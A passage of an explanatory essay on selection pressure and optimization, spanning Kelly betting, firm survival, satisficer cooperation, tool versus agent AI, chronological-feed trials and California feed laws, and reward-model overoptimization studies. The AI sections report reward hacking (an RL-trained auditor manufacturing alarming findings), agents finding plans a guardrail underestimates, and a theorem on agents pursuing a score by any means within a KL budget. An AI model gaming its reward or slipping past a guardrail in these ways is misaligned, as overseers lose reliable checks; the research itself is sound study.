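So far, higher returns have come without extra risk. Suppose a gambler starts with $100 and can bet repeatedly on a coin that wins 60% of the time and pays even money. Each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so a gambler who maximizes expected wealth stakes everything on every toss. After ten tosses the expected wealth is $619, but the chance of having any money left is 0.6%.

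A cautious gambler who stakes 20% of their money on each toss never goes bankrupt, and has about $750 if 60 of the first 100 tosses win. The 20% comes from the Kelly rule of 1956, which maximizes the expected growth rate of wealth. In asset markets the odds depend on what other traders do, but Blume and Easley explain that the market still selects for the growth rate of a trader's share of total wealth. A perfectly rational investor with some other goal can therefore lose out to one whose rule can't be explained as maximizing anything.

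Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, show that maximizing expected profit can ruin firms too, even though firms aren't forced to stake everything. In their model, a firm's earnings vary randomly around a positive average. The firm keeps whatever it doesn't pay its owners in a reserve, and it fails when the reserve reaches zero. Profit means the expected total of payments to the owners, with later payments discounted.

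A bigger reserve protects against a run of losses, but each extra dollar in it adds less protection than the one before. At some level, a dollar paid out now is worth more to the owners than a dollar kept as insurance. The maximizer pays out everything above that level, so a long enough run of losses will eventually use up its reserve. Dutta and Radner prove that a maximizer fails with certainty and that its expected lifetime is finite.

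Now take a cautious firm that pays its owners a fixed amount w each year, less than its average earnings m. Its chance of surviving forever is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s)

where y is the starting reserve and s is the variance of a year's earnings. Suppose two firms both earn $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and the interest rate is 10%. The maximizer's best reserve works out at $5.74 million, and both firms start with that much.

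| | Maximizer | Cautious firm |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to owners | Everything above a reserve of $5.74 million | $750,000 a year |
| Expected value of those payments | $10 million | $6.1 million |
| Chance of never going bankrupt | 0% | 51% |

The maximizer lasts 27.5 years on average. If ten firms of each kind start every year, the number of maximizers levels off at about 275, because failures eventually match new entries. About five of each year's ten cautious firms never fail, so after a century there are more than 500 cautious firms, and the number keeps growing.

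The cautious firm still has to attract investors, who would rather have $10 million than $6.1 million. Dutta and Radner argue that it usually can, because the most productive firms are too few to absorb all the available money. If anyone could copy the best firm instantly and without limit, investors would fund only maximizers. Each maximizer would still fail eventually, but another would replace it.

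This exception matters for software, which is much easier to copy than a factory. The theorem also counts firms regardless of size. Dutta and Radner mention an earlier model in which firms that aim to survive become the most numerous, while the few remaining maximizers hold most of the wealth. If one maximizer serves a billion users and 500 cautious firms serve a thousand each, most firms are cautious, but their restraint protects only a small share of users.

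These models also do not favor weak optimization as such. The Kelly gambler is a maximizer with a different goal, and Dutta and Radner's survivors may also be maximizing something other than profit. Keeping a reserve helps firms avoid ruin, but a satisficer with a badly chosen threshold might not keep one.

### When markets reward accurate beliefs

A related argument is that competition removes traders who hold wrong beliefs. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves this for complete markets, where traders can bet on every uncertain event. Survival then depends only on beliefs and patience. Among equally patient traders, those with the most accurate beliefs end up with all the wealth.

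Suppose two traders with equal wealth bet on repeated tosses of a coin. One correctly believes that the coin is fair, while the other thinks it lands heads 60% of the time. Before each toss, each divides their wealth between heads and tails according to those beliefs. After one head and one tail, the ratio of the second trader's wealth to the first's is multiplied by (0.6 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.96. After 100 tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, the second trader has 13% as much wealth as the first.

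The result can fail in incomplete markets, where traders can't insure against or bet on everything. The survey describes a case in which irrational optimists push up the price of an asset. Rational traders respond by spending more now and saving less, which is the right choice for them, but over time their wealth shrinks while the optimists' grows.

Even in complete markets, competition penalizes only the errors that cost a trader money. A platform that predicts clicks badly may lose advertising revenue to one that predicts them well. Angrier or worse-informed users affect a platform's survival only if they leave or someone makes it pay for the harm. Competition can therefore improve predictions of a proxy, such as clicks, without bringing the proxy any closer to what users want.

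### Satisficers that learn to cooperate

Restraint can also benefit an agent because of how rivals respond to it. In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (1998), Rajeeva Karandikar, Dilip Mookherjee, Debraj Ray and Fernando Vega-Redondo studied two satisficers who play the same game repeatedly. One of their games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

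Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Maximizers who meet once will both defect. The satisficers repeat their last move if it earned at least their aspiration level, and may switch if it didn't.

Suppose both players aspire to 2 points and a player who gets less switches moves half the time. Both are then dissatisfied with mutual defection. If only one switches to cooperating, that player gets nothing and soon goes back to defecting. If both switch at once, each gets 3 points and neither switches again. Starting from mutual defection, they take eight rounds on average to reach mutual cooperation.

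In the full model, aspirations drift toward what the players have been earning, with an occasional random shock. Karandikar and colleagues prove that if the drift is slow enough and shocks are rare enough, the players eventually cooperate most of the time. Neither player has to understand the game or see what the other did.

Against a rival who always defects, a satisficer who aspires to 2 points is never satisfied and keeps switching between cooperating and defecting. The rival averages 2.5 points a round and the satisficer 0.5. These results lower the satisficer's aspirations until it settles into defecting too, and both get 1 point. Two satisficers therefore do much better than an exploiter in a long game, although the exploiter always comes out ahead in a single round. Larger groups find it harder to escape mutual defection. With ten players, the chance that all switch in the same round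 is about one in 1,000.

### Tools that advise and agents that act

In AI, the selection argument developed during a debate over whether to build systems that only give advice. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in a 2012 critique of the organization now called MIRI. His example was Google Maps, which finds and displays the best route but leaves the driving to the user. Such a tool may search as hard as any maximizer, but it shows the user its best plan, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives, without carrying it out.

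The writer Gwern Branwen replied in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing first that a person who has to approve every step makes the system slower and more expensive, and can't keep up at all with thousands of small decisions. Branwen concludes that users who let the system act will outcompete those who don't.

The essay then argues that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. Learning and reasoning involve choices, such as which data to collect, which experiment to run, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. Training a system to act well can improve these choices, so an agent should eventually be better than a tool even at answering questions. If so, anyone who sticks to tools gives up speed and quality, and an agreement to build only tools would be unstable.

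The economic half of Branwen's argument has held up well. The chatbots of late 2022 were close to Karnofsky's tools, since they could only produce text for a person to read. Within a few years, developers had connected them to web browsers, code interpreters and other software, and by 2026 the leading models write code, run it, read the errors and try again. Many coding agents ask permission before some steps, but users can often turn this off, and they have the reason Branwen described for doing so.

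The record on intelligence is more mixed. For several years after the essay, much of the progress in language models came from predicting text that people had already written, and the models chose neither their data nor their experiments. Reinforcement learning became central later, when developers trained models to reason at length before answering. These models do choose what to work on next, as Branwen expected, even if they only produce an answer in the end. Tools also remain competitive where people only want an answer. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein shapes, and biologists decide what to do with the predictions.

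Another weakness of Karnofsky's proposal is that users can easily turn a tool that recommends good actions into an agent. A short program can query the tool for an action, carry it out, report the result and repeat. The restraint therefore holds only if everyone with access to the tool chooses not to run such a program.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more thorough version of Karnofsky's tool in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track uncertainty, so an answer would reflect all the theories that fit the evidence. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, which searches for the action that best serves a goal, Scientist AI would have no goals in the world.

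The argument that Scientist AI could be competitive has two parts. First, much of what people hope to get from advanced AI is scientific progress, and a system that only proposes explanations and predicts the results of experiments could speed that up while people decide what to do and act. Second, others may build agents anyway, and Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

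As a guardrail, Scientist AI wouldn't have to outcompete agents, because developers would use the two together. This is a better answer than hoping customers will prefer advice, but it doesn't remove the competitive pressure. Checking takes time and computing power, and a rival without a guardrail could take any action that the guardrail blocks. The risk allowed per action also has to be very low when an agent acts often, because small risks add up, as they do for a quantilizer.

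A guardrail applies a threshold, so it shares a weakness with satisficing. An agent that keeps proposing plans until one passes will tend to find plans whose danger the guardrail underestimates. Scientist AI would have to recognize dangerous plans even when the agent disguises them, so it must keep up with the most capable agents even though it doesn't compete with them for customers.

### When restraint survives

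Whether the risk of disaster protects careful AI developers from reckless competitors depends on whom a disaster ruins and how soon. Suppose a reckless developer grows by 50% a year but has a 2% chance each year of a disaster that destroys it, while a careful one grows by 20% a year with no such risk. If they start at the same size, the reckless developer has an 82% chance of surviving ten years, and if it does, it will be about nine times as large as the careful one. The reckless developer will almost certainly fail within a few centuries, but that is too late to help the careful one compete.

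If the disaster destroys both developers, the careful one gains no advantage. It has the same 82% chance of surviving the decade as the other, and is smaller if it does. The risk of ruin favors careful developers only when the ruin falls mainly on whoever took the risk. Laws that make developers pay for the harm they cause would move incentives in that direction, but no developer can pay damages greater than the company is worth.

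A developer that removes its guardrail gets the extra sales but shares the extra danger with everyone, just as whoever pushes harder in the posting contest keeps the gain. When the gain is private and the harm is shared, restraint is unlikely to last unless rivals can respond to each other or an outsider enforces a rule.

Repeated contact makes such responses possible. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and they compete with every release, so conditions are fairly good for the kind of cooperation that Karandikar and colleagues found. But their result requires the game to continue. If a company believes that one more step could give it a permanent lead, it has the same reason to defect as a player in a single-round game.

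## Controlled experiments: chronological feeds against ranked feeds

Models rely on assumptions about how people react to a feed. Several research teams have instead measured those reactions by switching real users from ranked feeds to chronological ones, or the reverse, and comparing them with users who were not switched. The results are fairly clear about the effects on individual users who switch, but much less clear about what happens when everyone on a platform switches, which is the case that matters for flooding.

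### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known trial, which was run with Meta around the 2020 US election. A randomly chosen group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a newest-first feed for three months, while a comparison group kept the default ranking.

Users with the newest-first feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But on both platforms they saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) quotes the trial's figure for Facebook, where the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower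 under ranking than under time order, or about 69% higher under time order than under ranking.

A ranking system can promote posts likely to draw reactions and push down sources the company distrusts. A chronological feed does neither, which would explain why users saw both less abuse and more junk.

None of this significantly changed how polarized users were, how much they knew about politics, or the other key attitudes that Guess and colleagues measured.

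The comparison depends on how Facebook ranked posts during the trial, and Meta changed the ranking partway through. The company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Bagchi and colleagues point out that Guess and colleagues did not report these measures. In a separate Meta dataset covering more than a thousand news outlets, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election, in a period that overlapped with the trial.

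For every 100 untrustworthy posts in a chronological feed, a ranked feed of the same length had about 59. If the emergency measures cut the ranked figure by 24% throughout the trial, it would have been about 78 without them. By this rough calculation, time order would still have raised the untrustworthy share, but by 29% instead of 69%. The correction may be too large, because the measures began when the trial was almost half over, or too small, because a surge of election misinformation could have hidden part of their effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

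Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. The critique by Bagchi and colleagues makes that caveat more important, because for much of its run the trial compared chronological feeds with a version of Facebook's ranking that had unusually strong safeguards. They conclude that ranking can reduce misinformation but that nothing guarantees a company will keep ranking that way. Some Facebook employees say the company dropped the safeguards for the sake of growth.

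### Switching ranking on and off at X

In 2023, X let each user choose between a ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab, so outside researchers could run a trial without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one tab, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed both surveys. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

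Before the trial, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The trial therefore tested both switching ranking on for people who had not been using it and switching it off for people who were used to it.

| | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then ranked | Ranked throughout | Ranked, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
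| Prioritized issues important to Republicans (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching ranking on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also made opinions more conservative, by 4.7 percentage points on policy priorities and by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Party loyalty and affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than the other) didn't change.

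Switching ranking off had no comparable effect. The opinion index moved by an estimated +0.02, whereas it would have moved by about −0.12 if switching ranking off had undone the effect of switching it on. Lack of data doesn't explain this result, because three times as many participants had started with the ranked feed as with the chronological one.

The middle columns of the table may show why. After seven weeks, people who had switched ranking on had similar opinions to people who had used it all along. On Zelensky, for instance, the figures are 40.9% and 41.0%. The two groups differ in age, education and race, so the match may be partly luck. But we would expect it if ranking changes people's views fairly quickly and the change lasts.

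Gauthier and colleagues also compared the contents of the two feeds. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Posts in the ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organizations supplied 11% of posts in the ranked feed and 27% in the chronological feed, while political activists supplied 27% of the ranked feed and 22% of the chronological one. Conservative posts made up 17% of the ranked feed and 15% of the chronological one. Liberal posts also made up a larger share of the ranked feed, but the difference was smaller.

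People who saw more from conservative activists under ranking also began to follow more of them, and a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows. Gauthier and colleagues examined the chronological feeds that participants had, or would have had if they had opened that tab. Among people who started with a chronological feed, those who switched to ranking for the trial had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds, or roughly 24 posts in every 100 instead of 15. If they then switched back, their posts would be ordered by time but would come from accounts that ranking had helped lead them to follow. People who switched ranking off did not significantly change which kinds of accounts they followed.

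This is good evidence that a chronological feed can inherit earlier optimization, but weaker evidence that the inheritance explains why opinions did not move back. Nobody in the trial switched ranking on and then off, and at most 599 people supplied the feed data from the end of the trial. People may simply keep an opinion once they have it, whatever they read next. Those who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues found that age, education and other measured characteristics do not account for the asymmetry, but could not rule out differences in personality.

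Guess and colleagues took Facebook users off a ranking that was already the default and found no effect on attitudes, the same result as on X. Given the asymmetry, this result can't show that ranking had never affected those users. Gauthier and colleagues note that political polarization fell when other researchers paid people to leave Facebook altogether in 2018. Unlike reordering the feed, leaving cuts users off from the accounts they follow.

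In the two trials, ranking also had opposite effects on the amount of political content, reducing it on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and increasing it on X in 2023. The effect of switching to a chronological feed therefore depends a good deal on which ranking algorithm it replaces and who owns that algorithm.

### Which accounts gain from ranking

In February 2023, shortly before Twitter became X, Milli and colleagues collected the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 US users, capturing both feeds at the same moment so that they could be compared for each person. According to the summary in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025), the ranked feed contained more emotional posts and more attacks on political opponents, which were not necessarily what users said they preferred. This gap between what people react to and what they say they want is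 a clear example of the proxy problem.

Efstratiou and colleagues used the same data to find which accounts gained from ranking. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many people saw each account in each type of feed. The owner, Elon Musk, appeared in 94 of the 376 chronological feeds and in 179 of the ranked ones. Political provocateurs and viral-content accounts also made large gains. *The Onion*, the Associated Press and the *New York Times* lost the most. The chronological feeds contained about 22,900 accounts in total, and the ranked feeds about 11,800.

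Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning ones, whether the reader was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. Before Musk bought Twitter, its own researchers had found something similar in an experiment that assigned about two million users to chronological or ranked feeds. But in the 2023 data, the advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues adjusted for other account characteristics, though left-leaning accounts still lost somewhat. Accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted gained the most, and those that posted more agitating content also gained. Accounts with official business or government verification lost, as did those that often posted links.

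These are correlations, and they explain only about a quarter of the variation between accounts. A language model labeled which posts were agitating, and its labels agreed only moderately well with a human check of 200 posts. Still, if agitating posts reach more people, anyone who wants an audience has a reason to write them, much as creators add clickbait in the model of Immorlica and colleagues.

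Chronological order has a drawback here too. Participants with chronological feeds were more likely to see the same accounts as others on their own political side. This sorting was weaker in the ranked feeds, where exposure was also more concentrated on a few prominent accounts.

A feed can also be ranked for a different target. Gauthier and colleagues mention an independent experiment in which a browser extension moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or partisan hostility up or down within X's ranked feed. This changed how people felt about the other party, which neither of the switches in Gauthier and colleagues' own trial did. Replacing the proxy may therefore work better for some purposes than abandoning ranking, though someone has to maintain the new proxy and defend it against people who learn to game it.

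### Why the trials can't test flooding

In each of these studies, researchers changed or recorded individual users' feeds, while the platform stayed the same for the people writing posts. Suppose someone has a million followers, 1% of whom are in a trial of chronological feeds. Posting ten times as often might bring close to ten times as much exposure among those 10,000 followers. But it would gain much less among the other 990,000 if the ranking doesn't reward volume, and it might annoy them. The poster also doesn't know who is in the trial, or even that there is one, so the sensible choice is to keep posting as before.

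The trials therefore leave out the posting contest. They measure how time order performs on posts that people wrote for ranked feeds. X is a partial exception, because users there could already choose time order, and about a quarter of the participants had done so before the trial. This gave posters on X some reason to care about recency, but they would have much more reason if the other three-quarters also chose time order.

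The trials could be biased in either direction. If everyone used time order, spammers would gain more from posting often, so the trials probably make chronological feeds look cleaner than they would be. But agitating posts would lose the extra reach they get from ranking, and people might write fewer of them. Ranking also affects the chronological feeds in the trials, because most users still have ranked feeds and repost what they find there to followers who read in time order. For both reasons, the trials might understate the benefits of a complete switch. The data don't show which bias is larger.

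The trials also do not measure how many users would leave a platform that switched to a chronological feed. Guess and colleagues found that time spent dropped substantially, and Gauthier and colleagues paid participants to stay on their assigned feed. A platform that switched on its own, without paying users to stay, could lose them to competitors that kept ranking. A law that applies to every platform would remove much of that disadvantage.

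### Laws that restrict personalized feeds

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires only that the largest platforms offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The ranked version can remain the default. On X, where the chronological feed was also optional, three-quarters of the trial's participants had used the ranked feed. The Dutch ruling against Meta made the alternative more useful by requiring the company to remember a user's choice.

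California went further with a 2024 law, SB 976, which forbids platforms from giving users they know to be minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines this as a feed that selects or prioritizes posts using information about the user or the user's device. Posts from accounts that the user has expressly asked to see are exempt, so a feed of followed accounts remains legal. Platforms must also let parents limit their child's time on personalized feeds, with a default of one hour a day. From January 2027, platforms will have to assess whether users are minors, following rules set by the state's attorney general.

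The law restricts personalization, which isn't quite the same as optimization. A platform could apparently sort posts by total likes, because that uses no information about the particular user. In simulations by Saeed and colleagues, a similar rule gave users of a TikTok-like platform much worse feeds than chronological order did.

NetChoice, an industry group, challenged the law soon after it passed. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, left most of it standing in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025). Because the court wanted evidence about each platform's own feed, Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately, arguing that a personalized feed is the platform's own speech. Meta's complaint (2025) relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that protects a platform's editing of other people's posts but leaves open whether that protection covers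 feeds that respond only to users' behavior.

On August 5, 2026, federal district judge Edward Davila refused to block the feed provisions. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026) reasoned that a company expresses a view when it bans hate speech or nudity, but not when a model fills a feed with whatever a user is likely to watch. In his view, such a feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests." The law still lets platforms remove or demote posts under their own rules.

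The studies of X and Twitter don't fit the mirror description very well. In them, ranking increased the conservative share of political posts for Democrats as well as for Republicans and independents, favored accounts close to the owner, and changed whom people chose to follow. X isn't a party to the case, and the other platforms may behave differently. If their feeds do push in a particular direction, the companies could more plausibly argue that ranking carries a message of their own, and the state could more plausibly argue that it influences children.

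Later in August, Davila also declined to suspend the provisions during the appeal because the companies had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In September, the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to step in, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). California responded in October that personalized feeds are addictive and harm children, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

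California has also passed a stricter law, AB 1709, which bans personalized feeds and autoplay for users under 16 from January 1, 2027. Fines can reach $50,000 for each affected child (Rijo, 2026, *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban*). Meta, TikTok and Google have all sued over this law too (Law360, *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*). The bill began as a complete ban on social media for young people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, says it worked with lawmakers to narrow the bill to design features (EPIC, 2026).

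Meta argues against SB 976 that a state could hardly make bookstores abolish their categories and shelve books in random order, according to MediaPost's *Tech Platforms Sue To Block California Law Restricting Recommendations*. Meta also says the law would make it harder to demote posts that some teenagers find upsetting but that break no rule. The second objection is more serious, although the law does let users ask for particular material to be blocked or demoted.

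Others object that the law harms teenagers. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mackey (2026) says in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* that the law stops young people from using the internet to its full potential. Calvert (2026) complains in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* that the law makes it harder for them to find lawful posts they enjoy.

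Supporters reply that the feeds exist to hold children's attention. EPIC (2026) says leaks and whistleblower reports showed that companies knew their engagement features were profitable but bad for users. The California Attorney General's office accuses the companies of using such features to keep children on their platforms for hours (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children*, 2025).

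### How far the experiments support these laws

The evidence is strongest for time spent on the platforms, which matters because the main purpose of California's law is to reduce compulsive use. In the Facebook and Instagram trial, people used both platforms substantially less when the feed was chronological. On X, the drop among people who switched ranking off was small and could have been due to chance.

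There is much less evidence on health. California's legislature cited poor sleep, depression and self-harm among its reasons for acting. Gauthier and colleagues asked about life satisfaction and found no significant change. Their participants were about 50 years old on average and the trial lasted seven weeks, so the result is weak evidence about 14-year-olds who have used a feed for years. It also provides no support for the claim that chronological feeds make people feel better.

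In the X trial, ranking changed people who were new to it, and removing it later did not change them back. If that holds for teenagers, an unpersonalized default will do most for those opening their first account, because they will choose whom to follow without the ranking's influence. An option to switch, as under the European rule, will do less for someone who has used a ranked feed for five years. The finding also suggests a weakness in age limits, because someone who gets a ranked feed for the first time at 16 or 18 is in the same position as the participants who switched ranking on.

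The rise in untrustworthy content on Facebook is a real drawback of chronological feeds, but these laws don't make it inevitable. SB 976 permits a platform to demote an unreliable source for everyone, which requires no information about the reader. The sensible way to comply would be to drop personal predictions but keep demoting unreliable sources, since sorting everything by time would remove both.

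The laws may show whether the feeds would then fill with spam. If the California and New York rules take effect in January 2027, they will move a large share of teenagers in two big states to unranked feeds at once, with no researcher choosing who takes part. That could be enough of the audience to make posting every ten minutes worthwhile for an account that sells to American teenagers.

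## Experiments on AI models: how far a score can be pushed

Researchers who study AI models can choose how hard to optimize a model for a score, then measure how good its answers really are. Researchers who ran the feed trials could switch ranking on or off, but they couldn't make it ten times stronger.

In the standard experiment, researchers collect comparisons between pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then optimize a language model for the reward model's score, which is a proxy for answer quality. At each level of optimization pressure, they check the answers against a more accurate measure.

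Human judgment is the obvious truer measure, but collecting as many judgments as the experiment needs is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the 2022 study that set the pattern for later experiments, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90% of the labels. They could then score any answer with both a proxy and the gold model.

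They optimized for the proxy score in two ways. Best-of-n draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To measure how far a model had moved from its starting point, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, in units called nats. For best-of-n this is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats when n is 1,000 and 10 nats when n is 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows these curves:

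- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The α term is the benefit of optimizing, and the β term is the damage from the proxy's errors, which eventually outgrows the benefit. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

The proxies must have had some flaw other than the kind of noise in the example of the coach who picks players by height, because that kind of noise alone would never make the gold score fall.

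Larger proxies and more training data both raised the gold score and reduced the damage. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the model being optimized mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

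Some later methods train the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the truer measure. Longer answers are a common way to game such comparisons, but correcting for length didn't prevent the pattern. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the range in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. Designers should therefore stop before that range, but they seldom know where it begins.

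### Stopping early

With best-of-n, stopping too early reduces the final gold score surprisingly little. If the gold score peaks at n = 1,100, the fitted formula gives the following results.

| Answers drawn (n) | Share of the greatest possible gain | Most often that a one-in-a-million answer can be chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 4 in a million |
| 16 | 80% | 16 in a million |
| 54 | 91% | 54 in a million |
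| 1,100 | 100% | 1,100 in a million |
| 60,000 | 92% | 60,000 in a million |

The last column uses the ceiling mentioned earlier, that best-of-n makes an answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw. This is because best-of-n can keep an answer only if at least one draw produces it. If each draw produces the answer with probability p, the chance that at least one of n draws does is at most n × p.

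In this example, drawing 54 answers improves the gold score about as much as drawing 60,000, with a ceiling more than 1,000 times lower. The gold score is an average, so it could look excellent while a rare disaster was becoming more common. The ceiling also limits how much more common that disaster can become.

A small n is also a good hedge for a designer who doesn't know where the peak is. Suppose the peak is at either 16 or 1,100. Drawing 1,100 answers gets the whole gain if the peak is at 1,100, but only 35% of it if the peak is at 16. Drawing 54 answers gets more than 90% of the gain in either case.

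In reinforcement learning, stopping early means ending the training run, and designers need a truer measure than the training reward to know when to do it. In *LegoEnv* (2026), which describes a method for building practice tasks for AI agents, a model trained on 1,516 of these tasks improved its test pass rate from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% within 40 training steps. After that, the pass rate fluctuated without a clear trend while the training reward kept rising, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought the model was still improving.

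Another option is to improve the proxy. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They first scored each investigation by how concerning its findings were, and then by whether it identified a planted behavior. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce unsupported conclusions. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and they included models with nothing planted to keep false alarms low. With these changes, audit quality rose steadily throughout training. The safe amount of optimization pressure therefore depends on the proxy, and a limit that suits one score may be far too loose or too strict for another.

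### Why a KL penalty gives a weaker guarantee

Developers who use reinforcement learning often add a KL penalty like the one in the rule of Marklund and colleagues. It charges the model w points for each nat of KL divergence from a reference model, usually the version it started from. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a derivation of the best policy under this rule. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

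(reference probability) × e^(score/w)

If scores run from 0 to 1 and w is 0.1, the best policy can make an answer up to e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely as it was. Halving w raises the limit to about 485 million. If scores have no upper limit, the multiple is limited only by the fact that no probability can exceed 100%.

A fixed KL budget has a similar weakness, because KL divergence is an average over all the answers a model gives. The divergence added by making one answer more likely grows only with the logarithm of the increase. Suppose a harmful answer has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model. The table compares three rules that all allow a KL divergence of about 6.2 nats.

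| Rule | Largest increase | Highest chance of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.2% | 500 times | 0.05% |
| Best-of-1,360 | 1,360 times | 0.14% |
| Any policy within the KL budget | 500,000 times | 50% |

A policy with a KL budget of 13.8 nats could give the harmful answer every time, so designers can infer little about the worst case from the KL divergence alone.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty didn't even improve the average. For a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping training earlier. They warned that this result might depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so the same divergence can mean very different amounts of optimization.

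### When the reference model imitates people

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why the penalty can fail even where it seems most reassuring, when the reference model is a good imitation of careful people. A model can stay close to the imitation and still do something terrible that those people would never do.

Suppose a careful programmer never deletes files without asking, but a model trained to imitate the programmer gives this a 0.1% chance. Training hardly penalizes the error, because the model still gives a 99.9% chance to what the programmer actually does. If this model is then used as the reference, an agent that deletes files without asking 0.1% of the time matches it perfectly and receives no penalty, even though the programmer would never do this.

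The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues is about an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the human's behavior. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length.

For any program that predicts the human well, there is a slightly longer one that does the same until some unprecedented event, then pursues a high score by any means. The existing data fits both programs equally well because it doesn't include the event. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the imitator has to give the longer program about a millionth of the shorter one's weight.

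Once the event occurs, the agent can behave as the longer program would. Switching adds at most about 14 nats in total to the agent's divergence from its reference model, and this amount doesn't grow with time. The agent can therefore pursue the score indefinitely while remaining "close" to that model.

More data doesn't help much. Some simple events that had never happened will occur, but others remain. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

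They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned between 0 and 1 point for each student reply, depending on how positive another model judged it to be. Unmodified Mixtral was also the reference model, and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

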